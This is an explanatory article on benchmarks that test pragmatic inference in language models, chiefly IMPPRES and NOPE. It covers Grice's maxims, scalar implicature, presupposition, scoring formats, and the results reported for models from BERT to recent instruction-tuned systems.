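# Benchmarks of pragmatic inference in language models: IMPPRES, GRICE, FLUTE and their successors

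## Pragmatic inference and how it is tested

Pragmatic inference is the step from what a speaker's words literally mean to what the speaker means by them. It depends on context and the purpose of the conversation as well as on vocabulary and grammar. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a listener who hears "Could you close the door?" closes the door instead of answering "Yes". Linguists call the study of such cases pragmatics and distinguish it from semantics, the study of what words and sentences mean.

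A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers have built test sets, or benchmarks, to find out whether such models grasp what speakers mean beyond the literal words. IMPPRES appeared in 2020, GRICE in 2021 and FLUTE in 2022, and several more have followed. They differ in size, wording and scoring, but they share concepts from philosophy and linguistics, many of which go back to the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988).

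### Grice's theory of conversation

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." She means that she is not going, although her sentence does not mean that. Grice called what Barb conveys an *implicature*, something a speaker suggests without saying and can later deny without contradiction. The exchange comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, which also shows why the difference between saying and suggesting matters. Barb is lying if she knows that she has no work to do. If she does have to work but knows she will go anyway, she has misled Alan without saying anything false.

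Grice wanted to explain how Alan gets from the words to the refusal. In lectures in 1967 and in print in 1975, he started from the idea that conversation is a joint activity in which people normally try to help each other. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four maxims under this principle, which Davies (2000) lists with their sub-maxims. Grice thought the same rules governed practical cooperation, so helping a friend build a house can illustrate each one.

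- **Quantity:** be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. The helper hands over several nails when the job needs several.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. The helper passes straight nails, not bent ones.
- **Relation:** be relevant. The helper passes a hammer, not a tennis racket.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. The helper does all this without fuss.

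When a speaker's literal words seem to fall short of the maxims, the listener looks for an implied meaning that would satisfy them. In an example from Davies, one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other answers, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Taken literally, the reply leaves the question open. The listener assumes that it is relevant anyway, and so concludes that the milk has run out and that the speaker will get more. Grice held that a listener must always be able to work out a conversational implicature this way, from the words, the maxims, the context and shared background knowledge.

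### From "some" to "not all"

Test builders have most often used the implicature from "some" to "not all". If Ann says, "Jo ate some of the cake," her listener can reason as follows.

1. Ann used the weaker word, "some". The sentence "Jo ate all of the cake" was available, is just as short, and is stronger: if it is true, Ann's sentence is true as well, but not the other way round.
2. The stronger sentence would have told the listener more about something that matters to the conversation, so Quantity favoured it.
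3. Ann is cooperative, so she had a reason for not using it. The likely reason is Quality: she does not believe that Jo ate all of the cake.
4. Ann is informed. She knows how much Jo ate, so she believes either that Jo ate all of it or that Jo did not.
5. She does not believe the first, so she believes the second: Jo did not eat all of the cake.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the listener can conclude only that Ann does not believe "all", and she may not know either way. "Some" sometimes conveys only this weaker message. If Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and Gina says "Some athletes smoke", he would naturally take her to mean that she does not know about the rest.

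A *scalar implicature* arises when a speaker chooses a weaker word over a stronger one on a scale, such as "all, most, many, some". The weaker word, here "some", is its *trigger*. Scalar implicatures are also *generalised*, meaning they arise in almost any context. Barb's "I have to work" carries a *particularised* implicature, which depends on the setting. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have meant that she was going to work. A speaker can withdraw either kind of implicature by what they say next, which is called *cancellation*. Ann can add "in fact, all of it", and Barb can add "but I might be able to leave early".

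Critics object that the same derivation would produce inferences nobody makes. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also stronger than "Some athletes smoke", so the same five steps would show that anyone who says "some" means "not several" and "not 13%". The linguist Laurence Horn answered by restricting the alternatives to established scales of common words, but "several" is also a common word, and the restriction does not explain why it stays off the scale. The philosopher Wayne Davis concludes that moving from "some" to "not all" is largely a convention that children learn along with the language. A correct answer on a test therefore doesn't show whether a model weighed what the speaker could have said instead or learned the convention from its training text. It is also not settled whether people weigh the alternatives when they make this inference.

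### Entailment, implicature and presupposition

Implicature differs from two other kinds of conclusion, entailment and presupposition. One sentence *entails* another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. For example, "Jo's cat ate some of the cake" entails that the cat ate something. A *presupposition* is what a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence, as "Jo's cat yawned" takes for granted that Jo has a cat. Presuppositions also have triggers, the words or constructions that give rise to them. The possessive "Jo's" is one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many others, including "stop" ("China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that it used to stockpile them), "know", "before", and the construction "It was X who ...".

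Linguists tell the three apart with two tests. The first is whether the speaker can go on to deny the conclusion without contradiction. The second is whether the conclusion still holds when the sentence becomes a negation, a question or the "if" part of a conditional. If it does, this is called *projection*. The sentence "Jo's cat ate some of the cake" leads to all three kinds of conclusion.

| Conclusion | Kind | Can the speaker deny it? | Does it survive in "Did Jo's cat eat some of the cake?" |
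|---|---|---|---|
| The cat ate something | Entailment | No | No |
| Jo has a cat | Presupposition | No | Yes |
| The cat did not eat all of the cake | Implicature | Yes ("in fact, it ate all of it") | No |

The denial test works for presuppositions only on the plain sentence, since "Jo's cat didn't yawn; Jo has no cat" is acceptable. For the survival test, negation alone is not enough. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, which looks like projection, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises trying several constructions.

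Researchers still disagree about whether presupposition belongs to pragmatics, since the meaning of the word or phrase that triggers a presupposition often seems to fix it. But the way listeners handle a presupposition that is new to them is clearly pragmatic. *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a colleague at a big-city university who arrives late and says, "I'm awfully sorry, my car wouldn't start this morning." Few staff there own cars, so nobody was assuming that the speaker had one, but listeners add the car to what they know and carry on. This adjustment is called *accommodation*, and it works best when the new information is unremarkable.

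### Where figurative language fits

Figurative language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal one. Four types matter for the test sets: sarcasm ("The weather's lovely", from a lorry driver in a blizzard), metaphor ("You're the cream in my coffee"), simile, which states a likeness openly but leaves the listener to work out its point, and idiom ("go viral"). Grice treated irony and metaphor as implicatures. The speaker says something so plainly false that, if it were all she meant, she would be openly breaking the maxim of Quality. The listener assumes she is still cooperating and looks for another meaning. Figurative language, like implicature, thus requires the listener to infer a message that the words don't state. The difference is that Ann does mean that Jo ate some of the cake, and adds something to it, whereas the driver does not mean that the weather is lovely.

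Beyond this, the classification is contested. A listener who hears an obvious falsehood can infer that the speaker means something else, but not what, and Grice's maxims alone do not determine whether the driver is being ironic about the snow or speaking metaphorically about the mood in his cab. Metaphors also often have several good paraphrases, while Grice's account seems to need one definite message. A commentator who calls Iraq "Bush's Vietnam", for example, may mean that the war was lost or that the reasons for it were misguided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on metaphor describes two rival views. In one, the words temporarily take on a new sense, so the metaphor is part of what the speaker says. In the other, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, nearly all talk is somewhat loose, and metaphor is only an extreme case whose message has no sharp boundary.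 Many idioms began as metaphors and became ordinary vocabulary, so a listener who understands "go viral" may be remembering its meaning rather than inferring it. The same is true of a model, so idioms are weak evidence of pragmatic inference unless the expression is new to the model.

### How the tests score a model

To benchmark pragmatic inference, researchers need items with a right answer and a way to determine the model's answer. They have used four main formats, each with its own *chance level*, the score expected from blind guessing. A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level.

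*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), which introduced IMPPRES, uses the premise "Jo's cat yawned". "Jo has a cat" follows from it, "Jo doesn't have a cat" contradicts it, and "Amy has a cat" is neutral. With three labels, random guessing scores 33%, but a model that always gives the same label can do much better if the labels are unevenly spread. For example, "neutral" is correct for three of the four presupposition control items in each IMPPRES group, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 75% on these items.

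"Entails" is also looser here than in logic. Most NLI data counts a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader of the premise would think it very likely true. Presuppositions can therefore count as entailed, and the model must accommodate them to get the label right. For scalar implicatures, a strict reader will call "some" neutral towards "not all", while a pragmatic reader will say "some" entails it, so IMPPRES gives its scalar items two sets of labels.

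In *multiple choice*, the model picks among written interpretations. The chance level is 50% with two options and 25% with four. The difficulty of an item depends on its wrong options, or *distractors*. If two of four options are absurd, a model that rules them out and guesses between the other two will score about 50% instead of 25%. A literal reading of the sentence makes a good distractor, because choosing it shows which mistake the model made.

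A third format compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to two completions, without asking it a question. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) took exchanges like Alan and Barb's and wrote each one out twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the coherent version, so chance accuracy is 50%. Ruis and colleagues note that this criterion is lenient, because a model can pass even if it would have continued with some third word. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which they did not have for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so they told those models to write "yes" or "no" instead.

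In the last format, the model answers in its own words and a person or another model judges the answer. This suits implicatures that cannot be reduced to yes or no. Ruis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks to borrow a stapler and hears, "Here's the key to my office." The reply conveys that she may use the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. Free answers have no fixed chance level because there are no options to guess from. The score depends on the judge's standards, and a lenient judge may pass a fluent answer that misses the implicature. The choice of format can therefore raise or lower a model's score even when the items are identical.

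Which formats are practical depends on how the model was trained. Jeretič and colleagues had to train their models on a large collection of NLI examples before testing them. *Instruction tuning*, which further trains a language model on instructions paired with good responses, removed that need because researchers can describe the task in plain English and read the model's reply.

Benchmark scores are easier to interpret when the test includes *minimal pairs*, which are two items that differ in one element that changes the right answer. For example, the reply "I have to work" implies "no" after "Are you going to Paul's party?" but not after "What are you going to do today?" A model that interprets the reply the same way both times is ignoring the context.

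*Control items* test knowledge that the target items require. The question "Did Jo's cat yawn?" still presupposes that Jo has a cat, but it does not entail that the cat yawned. Jeretič and colleagues checked that a model handled the entailment correctly before crediting it with identifying the presupposition, because a model that overlooked the question form would also conclude that Jo has a cat.

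A *human baseline* is the score people reach on the same items as the model. Ruis and colleagues had five native English speakers answer each of their test items. The average score was 86.2%, short of 100% partly because some exchanges have more than one reasonable reading and some answer keys were wrong. People also differ in how readily they draw scalar implicatures, so 100% is often the wrong target for a model.

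## IMPPRES: scalar implicature and presupposition in sentence pairs

IMPPRES, named for "implicature" and "presupposition", consists of sentence pairs in the NLI format. Jeretič and colleagues built it to test whether models trained on NLI data learn to treat implicatures and presuppositions as following from the premise, even when the training data contains hardly any clear examples of either. Models might learn this because the people who label NLI data rely on common sense, which includes pragmatic inference. Earlier collections were poorly suited to this test because each covered a single class of triggers, such as "some" or verbs like "know", and used judgements on a sliding scale, whereas an NLI model has to pick one of three labels.

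### How a program generates the pairs

Linguists wrote the templates, and a program used them to generate the sentence pairs. A template fixes the order of the parts of a sentence, such as a possessor, a noun and a verb phrase. The program fills each part from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each item is labeled with its grammatical features, which the program uses to make words agree and to avoid ungrammatical combinations. Some parts vary in length. For example, if the program fills a verb phrase with a verb that needs an object, it also adds an object.

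Generating sentences from templates gives the test builder close control over how items differ. The program can produce "Jo's cat yawned", turn it into a question, and pair both versions with "Jo has a cat", so the two items differ only in that change. But a model trained on such pairs could learn the patterns of the templates instead of the inference, so Jeretič and colleagues meant IMPPRES only for testing models that had learned NLI from other data.

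### Scalar items with two sets of labels

IMPPRES covers six kinds of scale. "Some skateboards tipped over" suggests that not all of them did, "These cats or those fish appear" suggests that the cats and the fish don't both appear, and "Banks are fine" suggests that banks are not great. The other three kinds are numerals (two and three, ten and one hundred), modal verbs ("can" and "have to") and ordinary verbs such as "run" and "sprint". For each kind, the program generated 100 *paradigms*, groups of twelve pairs that share the same words.

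In the paradigm for "some" and "all" below, each entry stands for a full sentence. For example, "some" stands for "Some skateboards tipped over" and "none" for "No skateboards tipped over".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
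| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |
| *Six controls:* all/none, some/none and all/not all, each in both orders | | contradiction | contradiction |

The logical labels are based on a strict reading, while the pragmatic labels include the implicature. "Not all" also carries an implicature. "Not all skateboards tipped over" is strictly true even if none did, but a speaker who knew that none had would have said so, and the listener concludes that some did.

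The most debatable pair has "all" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis. If all the skateboards tipped over, then strictly some of them did, so the logical label is entailment. The pragmatic label is contradiction because, on the pragmatic reading, "some" means "some but not all". But nobody has asserted the hypothesis. It is only a sentence to judge against the premise, so a reader who draws implicatures from what speakers say need not draw one from it.

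The pragmatic and logical labels differ on all six target pairs, so each of the model's answers matches the pragmatic label, the logical label or neither. Random guessing would put a third of the answers in each group on average.

The test needs both orders of a pair to catch a model that treats "some" and "all" as synonyms. Such a model will label both orders as entailment. For "all" followed by "some", this matches the logical label and would look like strict reasoning. For "some" followed by "all", it matches neither the logical nor the pragmatic label, which exposes the mistake. The six controls cannot expose it because they check that the model understands "not" and "none", and a model that confuses "some" with "all" will still label both as contradicting "none".

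### The presupposition items

A presupposition paradigm has nineteen pairs. The program starts from a sentence with a trigger, such as "Jo's cat yawned", and produces four more versions: a negation, a statement of possibility, a question and a conditional. It pairs each of the five with three hypotheses, giving fifteen target pairs. The other four pairs are controls, which match each new version with the original sentence.

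| Premise | Jo has a cat | Jo doesn't have a cat | Amy has a cat | Control: Jo's cat yawned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | – |
| Jo's cat didn't yawn. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |
| It's possible that Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
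| If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |

The labels for the three hypotheses are the same in every row because the presupposition projects, while those in the control column change because an ordinary entailment does not project. A model that always gives the same label scores exactly one third on the fifteen targets.

The conditionals in IMPPRES are simple by design. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let's CONFER* that they all end with a version of the uninformative "that's OK". This leaves out the harder conditionals, in which the trigger comes in the second half and the first half affects whether the presupposition survives.

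Jeretič and colleagues list eight kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Premise | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| "All" with a number | All six roses that bloomed died. | Six roses bloomed, no more and no fewer. |
| "Both" | Both flowers that bloomed died. | Two flowers bloomed, no more and no fewer. |
| Change of state | The cat escaped. | Before that, the cat was captive. |
| "It is X who", existence | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. | At least one person disliked her. |
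| "It is X who", uniqueness | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. | Nobody else disliked her. |
| "Only" | Only Lucille went to Spain. | Lucille did go there. |
| Possessive | Bill's handyman won. | Bill has a handyman. |
| Embedded question | Sue learned why Candice testified. | Candice did testify. |

### How many pairs there are

Published counts of the sentence pairs in IMPPRES disagree. Six scalar implicature sets of 1,200 pairs each and eight presupposition sets of 1,900 each would make 22,400. The paper by Jeretič and colleagues gives 25,500 in its text and 32,000 in its abstract on the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers.

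The copy of *IMPPRES* on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share datasets and models, contains 25,500 sentence pairs. Seven scalar implicature sets of 1,200 pairs account for 8,400 of them, and nine presupposition sets of 1,900 account for the other 17,100. Numerals and possessives are each split into two sets. One numeral set covers "two" and "three", and the other covers "ten" and "one hundred". One possessive set tests existence (Bill has a handyman), and the other tests uniqueness (he has only one). Averaging over the released sets therefore gives numerals and possessives twice the weight of the other kinds.

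### What the training data contained

Before testing any models, Jeretič and colleagues checked whether the models could have learned the answers from their training data, MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset drawn from many genres of writing and speech. About 22% of the pairs in its held-out development set contain a word such as "regret" or "stopped" that can trigger a presupposition. Such a word is only weak evidence that the pair tests presupposition, because the label may depend on something else in the sentence.

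Three experts in semantics and pragmatics read 200 randomly chosen pairs and marked those whose sentences were related by implicature or presupposition. Between them, they marked 42% of the pairs, but two or more agreed on only eight presuppositions and three implicatures. Just one of these pairs was of a type that IMPPRES tests, with a possessive as its trigger. The others were mostly loose inferences that depended more on knowledge of the world than on any particular word.

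Good results on IMPPRES therefore probably come from what a model learned before its NLI training, from ordinary text whose writers expected readers to draw pragmatic inferences. The argument is weakest for possessives, because even at one pair in 200, MultiNLI's hundreds of thousands of pairs could have given a model a fair number of possessive examples.

### The 2020 results on scalar implicature

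Jeretič and colleagues trained three models on MultiNLI and tested them on IMPPRES. The models are out of date, but their results show how the items work.

- **Bag of words.** This model represents each word as a list of numbers, adds up the lists for the premise and for the hypothesis, and picks a label from the two totals. Adding discards word order, so "Jo bit the dog" and "The dog bit Jo" come out identical.
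- **InferSent.** This model processes the words in sequence, from both ends, with a recurrent neural network.
- **BERT-Large.** Google's model first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and Jeretič and colleagues then trained it on MultiNLI.

On MultiNLI's own development set, the bag-of-words model scored 49.6%, InferSent 67.6% and BERT 86.6%.

BERT got nearly all the scalar controls right. The other two models were erratic on them, so only BERT's answers on the target items can be interpreted. For "some" and "all", 55% of those answers matched the pragmatic label, 36% matched the logical label and 9% matched neither. Guessing would match neither label 33% of the time, so BERT had learned how the two words relate.

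BERT did not use one reading consistently, though. It gave more pragmatic answers when the premise contained the weaker word, as in "some" followed by "all", than in the debatable reverse pair, "all" followed by "some". Negation lowered the rate, especially in the premise. BERT also gave fewer pragmatic answers for "some" followed by "not all" than for "some" followed by "all", although both pairs test the same implicature and a reader who concluded that not all the skateboards tipped over would get both right. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that "some" followed by "all" may be easier because it puts both words of the scale side by side.

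On three other kinds of scale, BERT treated the weaker and stronger words as synonyms. It labelled "good" as entailing "excellent" and "excellent" as entailing "good", and it did the same with "or" and "and" and with pairs of verbs. "Good" implicates "not excellent" because the speaker could have used the stronger word. A model that does not distinguish the stronger word from the weaker one cannot draw that inference, so these are failures of vocabulary and leave the question about pragmatic inference open. BERT's answers on modal verbs were spread over all three labels. Its answers on numerals showed no consistent pattern either, although Jeretič and colleagues allowed "Ten bananas were scorching" to mean at least ten, at least ten with the implicature that there were no more, or exactly ten. Of the six kinds of scale, only "some" and "all" gave evidence about implicature.

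### The 2020 results on presupposition

BERT did well on the presupposition controls too. It always recognised that a negated sentence contradicts the original, and it correctly labelled most of the questions, conditionals and statements of possibility "neutral". The bag-of-words model and InferSent scored at or below chance (33%).

When the trigger was in a plain statement, BERT accepted nearly all presuppositions of some kinds and almost none of others. It always accepted that "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica" entails that someone disliked Veronica, and it was equally consistent on possessives and "only". It almost never accepted a presupposition about number, such as "Exactly two flowers bloomed" after "Both flowers that bloomed died". Jeretič and colleagues suspect that the word "exactly" is the cause, because the people who wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses may have used it mostly in neutral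 ones and BERT may have learned that association. If so, the failure has little to do with "both". The two simpler models did better than chance on nearly every kind of trigger, and they scored over 90% on the uniqueness presupposition of "It is X who", whose hypothesis also contains "exactly".

The remaining question is whether the models also recognised presuppositions in negations, questions and conditionals. A model can give the right label here for the wrong reason, so Jeretič and colleagues filtered the results before counting them. For example, when a model correctly labels "Did Jo's cat yawn?" as entailing "Jo has a cat", the filter uses two of the model's other answers from the same paradigm.

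1. The model must label "Did Jo's cat yawn?" as neutral towards "Jo's cat yawned". This control rules out a model that treated the question as a statement.
2. The model must label "Jo's cat yawned" as entailing "Jo has a cat". If it misses the presupposition in the plain statement, nothing is there to survive in the question, and the correct label must have some other cause.

The answer counts as evidence of projection only if the model passes both checks. Where the models passed, BERT recognised the presupposition at least 80% of the time and the bag-of-words model at least 90%, but InferSent rarely did. The results were similar for negations, questions, conditionals and statements of possibility.

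Two further results weaken this evidence. Only BERT reliably labelled "Jo doesn't have a cat" as contradicting the premise, "Did Jo's cat yawn?" No model did reliably better than chance on "Amy has a cat", which differs from the presupposition by one name. A model that had inferred the presupposition should label this sentence neutral, because the premise implies nothing about Amy. A model that matched the words "has a cat" to "cat" would fail in this way.

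### Why a bag of words can seem to project

The bag-of-words model's high score is surprising, since a model without word order cannot represent what a question or a negation applies to. Jeretič and colleagues explain that projection, at least in these items, does not depend on word order, because a presupposition usually holds if its trigger appears anywhere in the sentence. "Jo's cat yawned" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" have almost the same words, so the model represents them similarly, and if it accepts "Jo has a cat" after the first, it will tend to accept it after the second.

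The filter should remove such cases, and it does remove many. Because the bag-of-words model scored no more than 33% on the controls, at most about a third of its answers can have passed the first check. Its 90% therefore covers a minority of the items, while BERT's 80% covers a much larger share, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the models.

Some sentences require more than spotting the trigger. "If Jo has a cat, Jo's cat yawned" contains the possessive, but the speaker does not take for granted that Jo has a cat. IMPPRES has no items of this kind, so a model could get a high projection score by applying the rule that a trigger always carries its presupposition.

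### The sentences that templates produce

Most of the generated sentences are grammatical, but many describe situations that hardly anyone would talk about. One example is "Sabrina only reveals this pasta". Another premise in the released data is "All ten guys that proved to boast might have been divorcing", from which the model should conclude that exactly ten guys proved to boast.

The strangeness of the sentences helps prevent a model from relying on situations it met in its training text, but it also makes the scalar items harder to defend. The inference from "some" to "not all" depends on a speaker who knows the facts and a listener who cares about the difference, and IMPPRES supplies neither. For the premise "Ten bananas were scorching", the pragmatic hypothesis is "One hundred bananas weren't scorching". Unless the conversation had raised the possibility of a hundred scorching bananas,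 it is hard to see why a listener would draw that conclusion. The labels can't reflect such doubts because they come from the template, not from readers' judgements. IMPPRES partly addresses this by including both logical and pragmatic labels, so a model that doesn't draw the implicature still gives a recognised answer.

Odd sentences are less of a problem for presupposition items, since a possessive triggers its presupposition whatever the sentence is about. Even so, a model may score low on odd sentences either because it cannot make the inference or because the unlikely wording interfered.

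### Later models on IMPPRES

Researchers have kept using IMPPRES, but nearly all of them changed the question, the items or the scoring, so their results are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

The first follow-ups used BERT-type models. *There is No Spoon* (Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Kabbara and Cheung tested BERT-Large and the similar RoBERTa-Large, both trained on MultiNLI, on slightly altered IMPPRES presupposition items. Models that had scored well on the original items often failed on the altered ones, which suggests they had relied on surface features of the wording. Azin and colleagues tested RoBERTa and its successor DeBERTa on IMPPRES and NOPE, a collection of presuppositions from real text. They measured *precision*, how often a label is correct when a model assigns it.

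| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Both models did better than BERT on ordinary NLI, but about half of their labels across the two collections were wrong. The pooled figures do not show how much of the difficulty came from IMPPRES.

Instruction-tuned models can go wrong when researchers pose the NLI task in a prompt, as Wörgötter and colleagues found with new items that followed the IMPPRES design. They began with 1,600 control pairs, such as "Did the unicorns hit the ball?" with "The unicorns hit the ball", where the right label is neutral. Given only a prompt, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12B-it got every plain statement right and almost every question wrong. The last two rows of the table give results for the versions of these models without instruction tuning, after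 the researchers trained them on NLI data.

| Model | Plain statement | "Might" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 100% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt only | 100% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on NLI | 100% | 95.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trained on NLI | 100% | 96.8% | 67.1% |

Adding six worked examples to the prompt helped little. Wörgötter and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. Scores this low mean the models also got most hypotheses without a negation wrong.

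On the target items, prompted Gemma accepted that the things a sentence mentions exist (that there was at least one unicorn, say) for 94.6% of questions and 91.7% of plain statements. None of its answers on questions would pass the IMPPRES filter, because it got every question wrong in the controls, so the 94.6% can't be read as near-perfect projection. BERT, an older and much smaller model, did better on comparable controls in 2020 because it had trained on the task. The prompted models may therefore have failed more because they misunderstood the labels, especially "neutral", than because they lack knowledge of questions.

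In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on IMPPRES items. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and none was newer than 2024. The items came from PUB, a later benchmark that recasts older test sets as multiple-choice questions. In PUB, the model judges whether the hypothesis is true, but Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the options with three statements: the hypothesis follows from the premise, it contradicts the premise, or the two have no clear relationship. They scored each option by the average probability the model gave to its words and counted only the pragmatic answer as correct. A model that reads "some" as compatible with "all" will choose "no clear relationship" when the premise says "some" and the hypothesis says "not all", which is correct under the logical labels of 2020 but wrong in this test.

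Performance varied even among related models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, without instruction tuning, scored above chance on the implicature items but not on the presupposition items, while the older Llama-2-13B, also without instruction tuning, showed the reverse. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored above chance on both.

In the most extensive run, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Entertain, then Cancel*) tested 40 open and seven closed reasoning models on the IMPPRES items for "some", "or", modal verbs and presuppositions. Their main prompt adds a speaker, which IMPPRES lacks. For example, the speaker says "Some boys play", and the model is asked whether it would take the speaker to believe that not all of the boys do. A "yes" is pragmatic and a "no" is literal. Neither counts as an error, so the result is the share of pragmatic answers rather than accuracy. A second prompt replaces "yes" and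 "no" with a three-way choice about whether the implicature follows from the sentence.

Kou and colleagues varied only how long each model reasoned before answering. In 30 of the 40 open models, longer reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. Modal verbs followed no such pattern. On 300 items, reasoning lowered the share of pragmatic readings by 13.6 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.2 points in the smaller Qwen3-14B and by 29.7 points in OLMo-3-32B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI. The items themselves may be part of the reason. "Jerry could wake up" hardly suggests that he didn't need to, so the pragmatic label is less natural for modals than for "some".

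The choice of prompt can reverse a finding. With the yes-or-no question, raising Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from its lowest thinking setting to its highest increased its rate of pragmatic readings of "some" by 21.2 points. With the three-way choice, the same change lowered the rate by 5.1 points. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differ in their questions as well as their answer options. One asks what the speaker believes, and the other asks what follows from the sentence.

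Presupposition items have a single correct label, so they can be scored for accuracy. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these items rose by 22.2 points, while its share of pragmatic readings of "some" fell by 28.2 points.

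## Presupposition in natural text and conditionals

In IMPPRES, a trigger's presupposition always holds, because the templates supply no context that could interfere. In natural text, context can interfere, and some conditionals block the presupposition. Researchers who used natural text therefore had to determine what readers infer before they could score a model.

### Triggers in real text

In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) searched a large corpus of contemporary American English for ten types of trigger. They kept 1,279 of the 2,482 passages they found, each with up to two preceding sentences as context, and left out all conditionals. For each passage, they wrote a second version with the opposite polarity, as well as a sentence stating the presupposition. For example, "Taoism reconnects aging to the great cycles of nature" became "Taoism doesn't reconnect aging ...",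 and both should lead a reader to conclude that aging was once connected to those cycles.

Five crowd workers then rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, on a slider from 0 to 100. To turn the ratings into NLI labels, Parrish and colleagues set cut-offs for each worker based on that worker's ratings of ordinary NLI pairs with clear answers. On average, a rating above 93.5 counted as entailment and one below 5.4 as contradiction. The majority label became the correct answer. The table shows how negation affected the label for six of the ten trigger types.

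| Trigger | Label unchanged | Entailment lost | Entailment gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time clauses ("before") | 96.0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Number words ("both") | 95.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| "It is X who" | 88.3% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Change of state ("melt") | 73.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| "Manage to", "fail to" | 70.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Verbs with a clause ("know", "say") | 31.3% | 62.7% | 3.0% |

Most presuppositions survived, as the textbooks predict. The last row looks worse than it is because Parrish and colleagues deliberately included verbs such as "say" and "think", which linguists do not generally expect to presuppose anything. The results for change-of-state verbs are more informative. Readers of "Brother S burst into tears" concluded that he had not been crying before, but readers of "didn't burst into tears" were mostly unsure, perhaps because a person can cry softly without bursting into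 tears. A template that labelled both versions "entailment" would have mislabelled the second.

Parrish and colleagues trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four NLI collections and tested them on these items. Where readers accepted the presupposition in both versions, the models were right about 90% of the time. Where negation had removed it, RoBERTa labelled only 32.7% of the negated sentences correctly and DeBERTa 32.1%. This could mean that the models had learned that a trigger always carries its presupposition, or that they overlooked the word "not". Both models were also right on only 39% of the items that readers had labelled neutral. People disagreed on some items too, with an individual worker's label matching the majority 81.5% of the time.

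Most NOPE items are labeled "entailment", so a model could score well by accepting any hypothesis that repeats words from the premise. To test for this, Parrish and colleagues rewrote 200 presuppositions so that they no longer followed from the premise. For example, "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group" presupposes that the town has two sides, and the rewritten hypothesis was that it has three. A bag-of-words model and InferSent lost much of their accuracy on these items. The two stronger models lost much less, so word overlap explains little of their success.

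### Surface cues in the IMPPRES items

The same kind of check gave a less favourable result on templates. Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, edited the IMPPRES items in four ways, and BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large often failed on the altered versions. Two edits change the right answer to neutral. Removing the possessed noun turns "Alice's painting is amazing" into "Alice is amazing", which leaves open whether Alice has a painting. Replacing the names in the premise makes it about someone else. The other two edits damage the input without changing the label, so a model that understood the sentences should do worse. The figures below are for the items that test whether the possessed thing exists.

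| Edit | Right label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | as in IMPPRES | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Possessed noun removed | neutral | 62.4% | 35.2% |
| Names replaced | neutral | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| Second half of premise cut | unchanged | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| Words shuffled | unchanged | 52.2% | 50.6% |

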